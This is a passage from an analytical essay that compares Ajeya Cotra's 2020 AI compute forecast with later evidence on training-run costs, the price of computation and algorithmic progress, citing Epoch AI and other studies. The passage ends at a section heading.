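In 2024 the trend pointed to a billion-dollar run somewhat later than Cotra had forecast. Cottier and colleagues looked at 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out, and found that training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Estimating costs from rental prices gave 2.5-fold. Leaving out models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost is a guess because Google doesn't sell them, raised the rate to about threefold. Extending the main trend from GPT-4's $40 million, they expected the largest publicly announced run to reach $1 billion by the start of 2027.

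Growth rates are more certain than the cost of any one model. Cottier and colleagues think their amortised estimates for models trained on ordinary graphics chips could be off by a factor of three or four, mostly because outsiders don't know the price paid per chip or the number of chip-hours. But the estimated growth rate depends on which models are included. Epoch AI had earlier found that the cost of large-scale systems rose about 1.6-fold (0.2 orders of magnitude) a year between 2015 and 2022, while the cost of all systems in its sample since 2009 rose about threefold a year.

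For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimated 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, equivalent to running 100,000 chips for about 100 days. Renting the chips at around $2 an hour would cost $490 million. Epoch got the same figure by adding the depreciation of the chips to the cost of power. This agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right, because both methods use the same chip-hours, which rest largely on vague statements from xAI. Grok 4 would have cost a billion dollars if Epoch's estimate were too low by a factor of two. That is quite possible with this kind of estimate, but the estimate could as easily be too high, and the true cost under $300 million.

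Adjusting for inflation widens the gap a little. Cotra's forecast is in 2020 dollars, and American consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter over the next five years, so Grok 4's $490 million is about $390 million in 2020 dollars.

In April 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave figures that are hard to reconcile with these estimates. Cottier and colleagues report that he thought developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, and as much as $10 billion within the next two years. They read this as an amortised cost. Amodei knew his own company's plans, but he was making a prediction, and a chief executive raising money has some reason to predict high costs. He may also have been counting more than the final run. If the ratio of 2.2 for total development compute holds for Grok 4, xAI spent about $1.1 billion on compute to develop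 it, excluding staff costs. That wouldn't make Cotra's forecast correct, though, since she expected the whole project to cost two to ten times the $1 billion she gave for the final run.

OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4.5 cost. In its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs for models released up to March 2025, including GPT-4.5, separately from the "derisking runs" that prepare for a final run. According to Epoch AI, companies spend much more on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models than on final runs. That spending could include a billion-dollar run, or it could consist of many small ones.

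Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive training run in Epoch's database month by month. In July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 after adjusting for inflation and about the same as when Grok 4 set it a year earlier. Had costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4, a run would have passed $1 billion around May 2026. Perhaps one did without anybody outside the company knowing.

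### Is run length a missing input?

Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten review, counts run length as an input that Cotra left out. Whether she did depends on what the dollars buy. For a rented cluster,

dollars = chips × hours × hourly price

FLOP = chips × hours × speed of a chip

Dividing one by the other gives FLOP = dollars × speed ÷ hourly price, and the hours cancel. For a cluster that the developer buys outright,

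dollars = chips × purchase price

FLOP = dollars × speed × hours ÷ purchase price

Here the hours stay in, and somebody who forecasts only the budget for chips will miss the growth that comes from longer runs.

Alexander and Cotra each account for run length consistently. Alexander defines willingness to spend as money for chips and data centres, so he needs run length as a separate factor, while Cotra forecast the cost of a run at rental prices, which already includes its length. Multiplying her spending growth by growth in run length would therefore count longer runs twice. Comparing her spending growth with growth in chip purchases is also a mistake, because the two can differ a good deal. Cottier and colleagues note that dividing their 2.4-fold annual growth in amortised cost by 1.2-fold growth in training time implies that the cost of clusters doubled every year, although they measured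 2.5-fold growth directly on a slightly different set of models.

Alexander's point is stronger for 2040. Cotra based her reasoning about that year on companies' cash and borrowing power, which is money for buying clusters, but she converted it into FLOP at a rental price. GPT-4's cluster cost about ten times as much as renting it for 95 days. At that ratio, a $100 billion run would need about $1 trillion of hardware, more than she thought a company could raise. If the run lasted 8.6 months, the longest that Epoch's figures justify, it would need about $360 billion. The developer could avoid paying for all of that by renting from a cloud company or using the cluster for other work afterwards, but someone would still have to pay to build it. So run length affects how far spending can rise, even though it isn't a separate term in the formula.

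### Spending after 2025

The cost of known runs had been growing much faster than Cotra forecast for 2025 onwards, which was a doubling every two years, or 1.41-fold a year. It grew 2.6-fold a year from GPT-3, at about $4 million, to Grok 4, at $490 million. Even the lowest estimate of recent growth, a tenfold rise between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026, is twofold a year.

Company budgets are growing faster still. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $1 billion in about nine days. If the question is whether a company could afford a billion-dollar run, the leading companies passed that mark well before then, whether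 or not any of them has spent that much on one final run.

The largest technology firms spend even more. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) that the four companies' planned capital spending had risen 77% in a year. The total is more than twice Cotra's limit of 1% of American GDP, or a little over $300 billion today. But her limit applied to a single training run, and this total pays for buildings, chips that serve customers, cloud computing that other firms rent and thousands of experiments. Grok 4 cost less than 0.1% of the total.

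The limit looks generous for a single run. A run priced at $300 billion would need about $3 trillion of hardware if it lasted as long as GPT-4's, or about $1.1 trillion if it lasted 8.6 months. Both figures exceed the four companies' total planned investment for 2026.

If the cost of the largest run kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 1% of GDP around 2033, about a decade earlier than on Cotra's path. Growth will probably slow before then, for the reason just given. A shortage of money could also slow it. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the capital spending of the same four companies plus Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would leave them relying on reserves, investors and lenders. Cotra had expected borrowing on this scale, but by a company close to building transformative AI. In August Epoch argued from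 Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in compute. Neither analysis covers the cost of a single run, and a company short of money could cut back on experiments or new data centres before its largest run.

### Too high in 2025, too slow afterwards

Cotra's central forecast of $1 billion was about twice the best estimate for the largest known run, $490 million, or 2.5 times after adjusting for inflation. That estimate is still well above her conservative case of $300 million. At the growth rate Cottier and colleagues measured, spending doubles in less than a year, so this was a small miss for a forecast made five years ahead.

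Her forecast of the growth rate was further off. She expected spending to quadruple every year until 2025, but the cost of published runs grew about 2.5-fold a year. She forecast 1.41-fold annual growth after 2025, which is probably too slow. If the measured trend continues from Grok 4, the cost of the largest run will exceed her forecast between August 2026 and spring 2027, and her forecast will go from slightly too high to increasingly too low. Only about a year of the period after 2025 has passed, and the one public series that covers it is flat, so the evidence against her later rate still comes mostly from growth before 2025 and from company budgets.

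## Did computation get cheaper as fast as forecast?

The largest known training run of 2025 cost about half what Cotra forecast but used slightly more computation, so each dollar must have bought more than she expected. Her 2020 report forecast 4e17 FLOP per dollar for 2025, and xAI got about 1e18 when it trained Grok 4. In 2022 she raised her forecast to 3.8e18, which was too high by a similar factor. Her forecast that the price would halve every 2.5 years has been more accurate than either figure.

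### How Cotra built the 2020 figure

For a rented chip,

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × 3,600 × utilisation ÷ rent per hour

Epoch AI uses the same relation in reverse to convert the FLOP of a training run into dollars. Nvidia rates the V100 at about 1.25e14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so with Cotra's rental price of $1 an hour and utilisation of a third, the relation gives 1.5e17 FLOP per dollar. Cotra's figure for 2020 was 1e17, which is the same to the nearest order of magnitude. Two halvings of the price in five years bring Cotra's figure to 4e17 for 2025.

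AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a review by a research group that studies AI forecasting, gives figures for the two past trends that Cotra compromised between. Computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years for 25 years, or 78% a year. Between about 2011 and 2017, the cheapest hardware improved at a rate of only tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 15% to 26% a year. Cotra's 32% is much closer to the slower trend.

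Some critics thought even that was too fast. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett cited an estimate that prices had halved only every 3.5 years over the previous decade, and he expected that pace to continue or slow further as chips approached physical limits. He considered the A100's improvement on the V100 particularly weak evidence for a faster pace. He put the chance that the report's hardware milestones were too optimistic at about 80%. A commenter replied that the price of computing in general was the wrong measure, because specialised chips, better networking and lower-precision arithmetic would make the price of AI training fall faster than that of other computing.

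Cotra also listed where the gains might come from. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she wrote that moving data around accounted for 70% to 80% of the cost of a GPU (a graphics processor, the type of chip most developers train on). She thought keeping memory closer to the processor could cut total costs about threefold, and replacing 16-bit arithmetic with 8-bit could halve them again. Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* gives the rest of her list: better transistors could cut costs by a factor of three, while spreading research costs over longer product lives, lower sale prices once designs settle, and economies of scale could each cut them by a factor of two.

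Multiplied together, these gains come to 144-fold over about 20 years, which implies that the price halves about every 2.8 years. Halving every 2.5 years would give a 256-fold fall over the same period. Her rate was therefore a little faster than the improvements she could name, though the gap is small for a list of guesses.

### Why she raised it tenfold in 2022

Two years later Cotra decided that her starting point had been too low and made three corrections, which Hadshar quotes. The V100 was already an old chip in 2020, and the A100, which replaced it late that year, was two to three times more powerful per dollar. Large companies paid a third to a half of the public rental price. Utilisation had also risen from about a third to perhaps a half. Together these corrections raised the 2025 figure by a factor of 9.4 (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5), from 4e17 to 3.8e18, but she did not change the halving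 time.

Each correction was reasonable, although Cotra had already used the A100 as evidence for her rate in 2020. Together, though, they implied a lower price for computation than OpenAI paid for GPT-4, the best-documented training run of 2022. An A100 that sustained half its peak speed and cost 40 cents an hour would deliver 1.4e18 FLOP per dollar, and Cotra's revised path gave 1.9e18 for the middle of 2022, about when GPT-4 was being trained. GPT-4's estimated 2.1e25 FLOP works out to 5.3e17 FLOP per dollar at the amortised cost of $40 million, or 2.6e17 at the rental cost of about $80 million. The revised path was therefore between 3.6 and 7 times too high when she published it.

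GPT-4's leaked details show where the corrections went wrong. OpenAI's chips reportedly sustained about a third of their peak speed, which is the utilisation Cotra had assumed in 2020. Their amortised cost was about 70 cents an hour, so owning them saved less than she supposed. OpenAI was also still training on a chip from 2020, so it had not yet benefited from the price fall that her trend predicted for the next two years. Her original forecast for mid-2022 was 2e17 FLOP per dollar, which is much closer to either estimate than the corrected figure.

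### One chip, many prices

Published figures for the price of computation can differ by more than the error in Cotra's forecast just because they measure different things. The most important difference is number precision. A chip can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 binary digits (bits), and shorter numbers make arithmetic faster but less accurate. Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 6.7e13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, 9.89e14 in 16-bit and twice that in 8-bit.

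| How the H100's computation is priced | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| 32-bit speed, 40% utilisation, $2 an hour | 4.8e16 |
| 16-bit speed, 40% utilisation, $8 an hour | 1.8e17 |
| 16-bit speed, 40% utilisation, $4.70 an hour | 3.0e17 |
| 16-bit speed, one-third utilisation, $2 an hour | 5.9e17 |
| 16-bit speed, 40% utilisation, $2 an hour | 7.1e17 |
| 16-bit speed, 50% utilisation, $2 an hour | 8.9e17 |
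| 8-bit speed, 40% utilisation, $2 an hour | 1.4e18 |
| 16-bit speed, 100% utilisation, $2 an hour | 1.8e18 |

All of these figures are calculated from the formula above, and the highest is 37 times the lowest. The row with 16-bit speed, one-third utilisation and a rent of $2 matches Cotra's 2020 method most closely. It gives 5.9e17, about 1.5 times her forecast for 2025.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts peak 32-bit speed per dollar of purchase price, excluding electricity, cooling and buildings, and notes that training usually runs faster at lower precision. Converting this to FLOP per dollar requires assuming how many hours the chip will run and adding the cost of the server and network around it. Leaving out electricity makes little difference. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, which at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour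 would be about $25 million, or 5% of the cost of the run.

Growth rates are easier to compare across these bases than levels are, provided each series keeps the same basis throughout. Levels in the rest of this section use 16-bit speed and rental prices, with 40% utilisation unless noted.

### What the price series show

In a study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, almost exactly the rate Cotra forecast. It doubled every 2.07 years for the GPUs typically used in machine learning research and every 2.95 years for the most powerful GPUs available at any given time. Most of those data come from before her forecast, so they mainly show that she described the past trend correctly. They are also evidence against the 3.5-year doubling time Barnett relied on, since machine learning GPUs had been improving faster than that.

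The best evidence for the years since is a 2026 Epoch AI analysis of 24 AI chips, based on their prices and estimated sales. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch divided the combined speed of all chips sold by the money spent on them, in constant dollars, so chips that sold more count for more. To compare chips with different number formats, Epoch multiplied peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 gets the same score in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, because it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

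Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year on the fitted trend, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. It rose only 6% a year up to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

The flat stretch reflects how Nvidia priced the H100. At the end of 2023, H100s gave about 26% more performance per dollar than A100s, which were three years older. Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, an account of the rental market, reports that sellers pitched the H100 as three times as powerful for twice the price. Buyers were short of chips, so Nvidia could keep much of the improvement as profit. In Epoch's series, the average H100 price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, so nearly all the later gain in performance per dollar came from new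 chip models.

The estimated growth rate also depends on how the trend is fitted, because the data include a flat stretch and a jump. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, from 5.6e11 to 1.4e12 bit-operations per second. That is 40% a year, compared with 49% for the fitted line.

Adjusting for number precision could lower the rate further. By the last quarter of 2025, more than half the money went on one Blackwell chip, the GB300, which Epoch scores at about 200 times the performance of Nvidia's P100 from 2016. That score is consistent with the GB300's speed in 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly to run models after training. Nvidia rates the GB300 as 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor, the GB200, in 4-bit arithmetic but no faster in the 8-bit arithmetic it quotes for training. Scoring the GB300 by its 8-bit speed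 would cut growth over the whole period to about 31% a year, almost exactly Cotra's rate.

| Series | Period | Growth in performance per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 2020 onwards | 32% |
| AI Impacts, cheapest hardware | about 2011 to 2017 | 15% to 26% |
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2006 to 2021 | 33% |
| Epoch AI, machine learning GPUs | 2006 to 2021 | 40% |
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold, fitted trend | 2023 to 2025 | 49% |
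| Same data, first quarter to last | 2023 to 2025 | 40% |
| Same data, GB300 scored at 8-bit speed | 2023 to 2025 | about 31% |

The last two rows are calculated from Epoch's data, and the rates in the two GPU rows come from Epoch's doubling times. None of these series measures what developers pay for computation in a training run. Epoch counts chips when companies buy them, and a developer may train on them a year or more later. Peak speed also overstates a chip's actual speed when memory or networking slows it down.

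In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman found that 16-bit speed per chip rose 36% a year, with further gains from new number formats. That figure doesn't account for prices, which also rose. After inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, so Epoch's 200-fold gain in performance is a 37-fold gain per dollar. That is still 49% a year over nine years, but much of it comes from the move to shorter number formats, which can't continue much longer.

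### Rents have swung more than chip prices

The rental price of computation can depart far from any trend. According to Latent Space, H100s rented for about $4.70 an hour at first, rose above $8 as start-ups rushed to get them, and later fell to around $2. At $8 an hour, a dollar bought about 1.8e17 FLOP, a third less than Cotra's 2020 forecast implied for mid-2023. The fourfold fall from $8 to $2 would take five years at the rate she forecast, yet the purchase price of the chip itself hardly fell.

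Compared with public rental prices, Cotra's forecast would have looked too aggressive in 2023 and too conservative a year or two later. Large developers probably saw smaller price swings, since they bought chips or signed long contracts. Small companies that needed chips immediately mostly paid the peak prices.

Rents have since come under upward pressure again. *The Great GPU Shortage*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, launched an index of one-year H100 rents and described surge pricing, with demand so strong that the index understated how hard it had become to find capacity. The 2026 shortage of memory chips also pushes costs up, because every AI chip needs a large amount of fast memory. Epoch's sales series stops at the end of 2025, so it covers none of this. If the shortage raised the cost of computation by 20%, it would cancel about eight months of progress at Cotra's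 rate, and a doubling would cancel two and a half years.

The amortised method of costing a run is also less reliable when rents for an old chip rise, because it assumes that chips lose value at a steady rate. If an H100 rents for more in its fourth year than in its third, it loses much less value than the method assumes, but its owner gives up more rent by using it. Amortised and rental costs will then diverge.

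### What Grok 4's money bought

The cost of a training run is a more direct test of the price forecast than any series of chip prices, because it includes the server, the network and idle time. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took 5e26 FLOP and cost $490 million, or 1.0e18 FLOP per dollar.

| | Cotra, 2020 | Cotra, 2022 price | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the run | $1 billion | $1 billion | $490 million |
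| FLOP per dollar | 4e17 | 3.8e18 | 1.0e18 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4e26 | 3.8e27 | 5e26 |

Cotra's 2020 forecast of spending was 0.31 orders of magnitude too high, and her forecast of FLOP per dollar was 0.41 too low. These errors happened to nearly cancel, leaving her compute forecast 0.10 too low. With the 2022 price and the same spending forecast, the forecast of FLOP per dollar would have been 0.57 too high and the compute forecast 0.88 too high.

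This result doesn't depend on a precise cost estimate. If Grok 4 used 5e26 FLOP, it would have had to cost $1.25 billion to match Cotra's 2020 price, or about $130 million to match her 2022 price. Epoch's estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but it is less likely to be too low by a factor of 2.6 or too high by a factor of 3.7.

Epoch estimated the run's cost from 246 million hours of H100 time. If xAI used twice as many hours, both the cost and the number of operations would double, so the price per operation would not change. That price depends only on the hourly price of an H100 and the utilisation, and the utilisation looks suspiciously high. Doing 5e26 FLOP in 246 million chip-hours requires each H100 to sustain 5.6e14 FLOP/s, or 57% of its 16-bit peak. That is above the 40% assumed here and the half that Cotra expected.

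Perhaps xAI did part of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which would make 57% of the 16-bit peak quite achievable. Otherwise, one of the two estimates is somewhat off. At 40% utilisation, the same chip-hours would yield 3.5e26 FLOP, or 7.1e17 FLOP per dollar. Cotra's price would then be too pessimistic by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.6, but the errors would still largely cancel, with Grok 4's compute 12% below her forecast instead of 25% above it.

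The GPT-4.5 training run is a second check. Epoch AI estimates that renting an H100 for that run cost between $1.50 and $3 an hour. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI got between 4.7e17 and 9.5e17 FLOP per dollar. This is above Cotra's 2020 path, which gave about 3.5e17 for mid-2024, and far below the 3.3e18 of her revised path. This check isn't fully independent of the first, because it uses the same chip and much the same rent.

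Inflation makes the 2020 forecast look a little worse. Grok 4 cost about $390 million in 2020 dollars, so each 2020 dollar bought 1.3e18 FLOP, 3.2 times what Cotra forecast. With the same adjustment, the 2022 figure was three times too high. The compute forecast is unaffected, because adjusting for inflation lowers spending and raises FLOP per dollar by the same factor.

Google is the main reason to doubt that 1e18 FLOP per dollar was the best price available. It designs its own chips, so it avoids Nvidia's profit margin. Epoch's sales analysis gives Google's TPU v6e almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100, counting only what Google pays for the chip. Epoch warns that this overstates the chips' advantage, because an outside buyer would pay more and the buildings and networks around them get no such discount. If Google's full cost per operation were a third of the rental price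 of an H100, a dollar would buy about 2e18 FLOP. Cotra's model estimates what the best-funded project could afford, and a Google run at that price would fall about midway between her 2022 forecast and Grok 4.

### Level too low, rate about right

Cotra's 2020 forecast underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy in 2025 by a factor of about two to three, which equals two to four years of falling prices at the rate of progress she assumed. Her 2022 revision overestimated it by a factor of at least three for a developer that rented or bought Nvidia chips, though perhaps by only two for Google. The revision was therefore no more accurate than the original forecast, and at lower utilisation it was clearly less accurate.

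The forecast rate of 32% a year was about right, if anything slightly low. Measured growth is about 31% to 49% a year, depending on how Epoch's data are counted. Comparing the two best-documented runs gives a similar result. At equal utilisation, an H100 rented for $2 an hour in 2025 delivered 2.2 times as much computation per dollar as GPT-4's A100s did in 2022 at about $1.40 an hour, an increase of roughly a third each year.

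Epoch's 49% is based on a single change of chip generation, so it is weak evidence that prices will keep falling faster than Cotra expected. The slowdown Barnett predicted has not happened, but his argument was mostly about the decades after 2030. Prices over the next few years will depend on whether Nvidia and its rivals pass on the gains of each new generation to buyers, which Nvidia largely failed to do with the H100, and on how long the 2026 shortages last.

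## How fast did algorithms improve, and why was this forecast furthest off?

Cotra's errors on spending and price nearly cancelled out, but nothing offset her error on algorithmic progress, which was much larger. She expected the compute needed for a fixed result to halve every 2 to 3.5 years, while the most widely cited later estimate for language models is a halving every 8 months. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, though, and researchers now disagree about how much of the measured progress came from better algorithms.

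### The forecast, anchor by anchor

Cotra separated gradual improvement in designs and training methods from breakthroughs that turn an impossible task into a feasible one. Her halving times describe the gradual kind. Each of the six anchors has its own halving time and ceiling.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Halving time | Gain per year | Ceiling on total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
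| Lifetime | 1e28 | 3.5 years | 1.22-fold | about 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 3 years | 1.26-fold | about 100-fold |
| Genome | 3e33 | 3 years | 1.26-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 2 years | 1.41-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 2 years | 1.41-fold | about 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 2 years | 1.41-fold | about 100,000-fold |

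The yearly gains are calculated figures. Anchors that need more compute also have more room for savings, and their savings mostly build up faster. The median compute requirements for the lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart with 2020 algorithms and 10 apart once both reach their maximum savings.

At Cotra's rates, algorithmic progress would reach the ceilings in 20 to 33 years if it did not slow down, between 2040 and the early 2050s. An error in the halving times therefore matters most before about 2040. After that, the ceilings determine how much compute a transformative model needs.

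### Six image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, Cotra's starting point, is based on only six open-source models. For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), they trained each model until it was as accurate as AlexNet, a 2012 network, on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The 44-fold saving compares AlexNet with EfficientNet-B0, from 2019. The curve through all six models shows a gain of 1.7-fold a year. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament that Hadshar analysed also used this measure.

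Hernandez and Brown pointed to a similar trend in mixed integer programming, a branch of mathematics that companies use for problems such as scheduling. On fixed hardware, the time the best commercial software took to solve a standard set of problems halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, Katja Grace's 2013 review of six areas of computing. She did not examine it in detail and relied on an adviser's reading, which gave halving times between 13 and 36 months.

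She then lengthened these times for two reasons. Nobody can yet work directly on a transformative task, so savings there have to come as a by-product of other work. She also thought that a transformative model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. Both arguments are sensible, but neither helps estimate how large the adjustment should be. Her final range was 24 to 42 months, and its slow end is slower than anything in her sources.

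### What later studies measured

In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated a halving time of about nine months, or a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, for image classification, the field Hernandez and Brown had studied.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, using each one's size, amount of training data and how well it predicted text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, which is close to a 3-fold drop each year and about a 22,000-fold drop over the whole period. The estimate covers only pre-training.

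The uncertainty is very large. Ho's later review of the field, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, based on updated data. He also concedes that the method wrongly assumes every developer has equally good algorithms at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

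Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, moved from text prediction to a broad range of skills. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability, and then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

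The weak point is k, which the team could estimate only from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. They used these because models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The generations gave values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. Because k is in the exponent, these small differences produce yearly gains of about 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result, which gives the highest gain, but found no good reason to leave it out.

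The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes each score level on an index of ten common benchmarks and draws a line through the models that set a new low for the training compute needed to reach it. For 2023 to 2025, the median slope is 16-fold a year and a weighted average is nearly 60-fold. Slopes for single levels range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, which suggests that each line rests on little data. Dropping Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, which used unusually large amounts of compute, lowers the weighted average to 44-fold but does not change the median. MIRI's overall judgment is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

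*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running models rather than training them. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Among models that anyone can download and run, whose prices competition should keep close to cost, the fall was about 3-fold a year after adjusting for falling hardware prices.

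### Three similar numbers

Ho's 3-fold for pre-training and the 3-fold in *The Price of Progress* look like confirmation of each other. Dario Amodei's guess in 2025 that algorithmic progress was running at about 4-fold a year looks like a third witness. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the three figures describe different things and that their agreement is a coincidence. (LLM stands for large language model.)

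The figure based on prices measures the cost of running AI, but Cotra's forecast depends on the cost of training it. Byrnes thinks the figure mostly reflects distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. As the largest models improve, so do the small ones distilled from them, which makes AI cheaper to use.

Amodei's figure probably includes engineering work that keeps more and faster chips busy. If a developer buys more chips, loses efficiency because the chips wait for each other, and then recovers it, Amodei may count the recovery as algorithmic progress. Cotra's model already includes that work in FLOP per dollar, which allows for utilisation, so it should not be counted again. Byrnes also notes that 4-fold a year would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years of work on the same basic design, which he finds absurd. But Amodei may have meant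 only the current rate, and he knows far more about training such models than Byrnes, who says he has no experience of it.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Cotra's model requires an estimate of how much less compute the first transformative training run will need because of what developers have learned since 2020. MIRI measured how much less compute a later developer needs to match an existing model, which is usually much easier than achieving the result first. The later developer knows the result is possible, may know roughly how the earlier developer achieved it, and can train on the earlier model's output.

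Distillation shows how large the difference can be. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, with about 3% of the training compute. By the MIRI method that is a gain of more than 30-fold, but somebody had to train BERT first, with the full amount of compute. Ho notes that if the largest run so far used 1e25 FLOP, distillation lets a smaller run match it but doesn't improve what another 1e25 FLOP run can achieve.

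So a rate of 16-fold or 60-fold a year would suit a forecast of how soon other developers could copy a transformative model, not of when the first one would arrive. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate comes closer to what Cotra needed, since it excludes models known to be distilled and follows those at the frontier of capability. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold figure also measures catch-up, because EfficientNet matched a seven-year-old result, though without distillation.

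### Gains that grow with compute

The 8-month halving time itself has a deeper problem. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed to reach the same score. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer, accounted for a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested factors, the total was less than 100-fold.

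They found most of the missing gain by testing models of different sizes. Before the Transformer, developers built language models as LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time. The Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a weak level of performance to 29-fold at a stronger one. Extrapolating to 1.3e22 FLOP, which they take as the 2023 compute budget, gives a 352-fold advantage. In 2022 DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to correct a mistaken rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data. The correction adds 3.7-fold at that scale, and everything else adds 2.6-fold. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The Transformer and the corrected rule account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

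Cotra's requirement assumes the algorithms of 2020, when the leading language models were already Transformers, so the largest single gain, 352-fold, belongs in her baseline. Without it, a little under 10-fold is left. Spread over 2017 to 2023, that is about 1.5-fold a year, barely faster than the 1.41-fold she assumed for her larger anchors. In a starker example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger modern models shows progress of about 63% a year if the baseline is an LSTM and none if it is an ordinary Transformer.

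Byrnes builds on these results to argue that the 8-month figure is mostly an artefact. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger, and the advantage over LSTMs had grown tenfold with size by 2025, a statistical model could show a tenfold algorithmic improvement even though no algorithm had changed since the switch. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to perhaps 10-fold, or about 30% a year, which is within Cotra's range.

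There are good objections to this. Ho's team tested for the effect in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, and their fits attributed very little progress to changes in how performance scales with compute. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that the data contain many models from after 2018, at various dates and sizes, so the method should report no progress if it found later models no better at equal compute. The commenter also said that date and compute rise together so closely in these data that the results are very noisy, so controlled experiments, even small ones, seem the better evidence here.

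The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, however, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. Ho accepts that gains probably depend on scale but objects that the team tested at no more than 1e18 FLOP and extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. The result comes from a single paper, and it can't explain why capabilities kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The experiments also stop at innovations from 2023, so they leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch researchers estimate that the early ones brought roughly a 10-fold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks, although they cost much more to run.

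If gains do depend on scale, Cotra's model has the wrong form as well as the wrong number, because it calculates effective compute by multiplying training compute by algorithmic gain as though the two were independent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the evidence against such a formula as conclusive, a more confident view than Ho's. Its extreme alternative is a model in which better algorithms raise capability only as far as there is enough compute to exploit them. Under any similar model, the slowdown in compute growth that Cotra expected after 2025 would slow algorithmic progress too.

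### Better data

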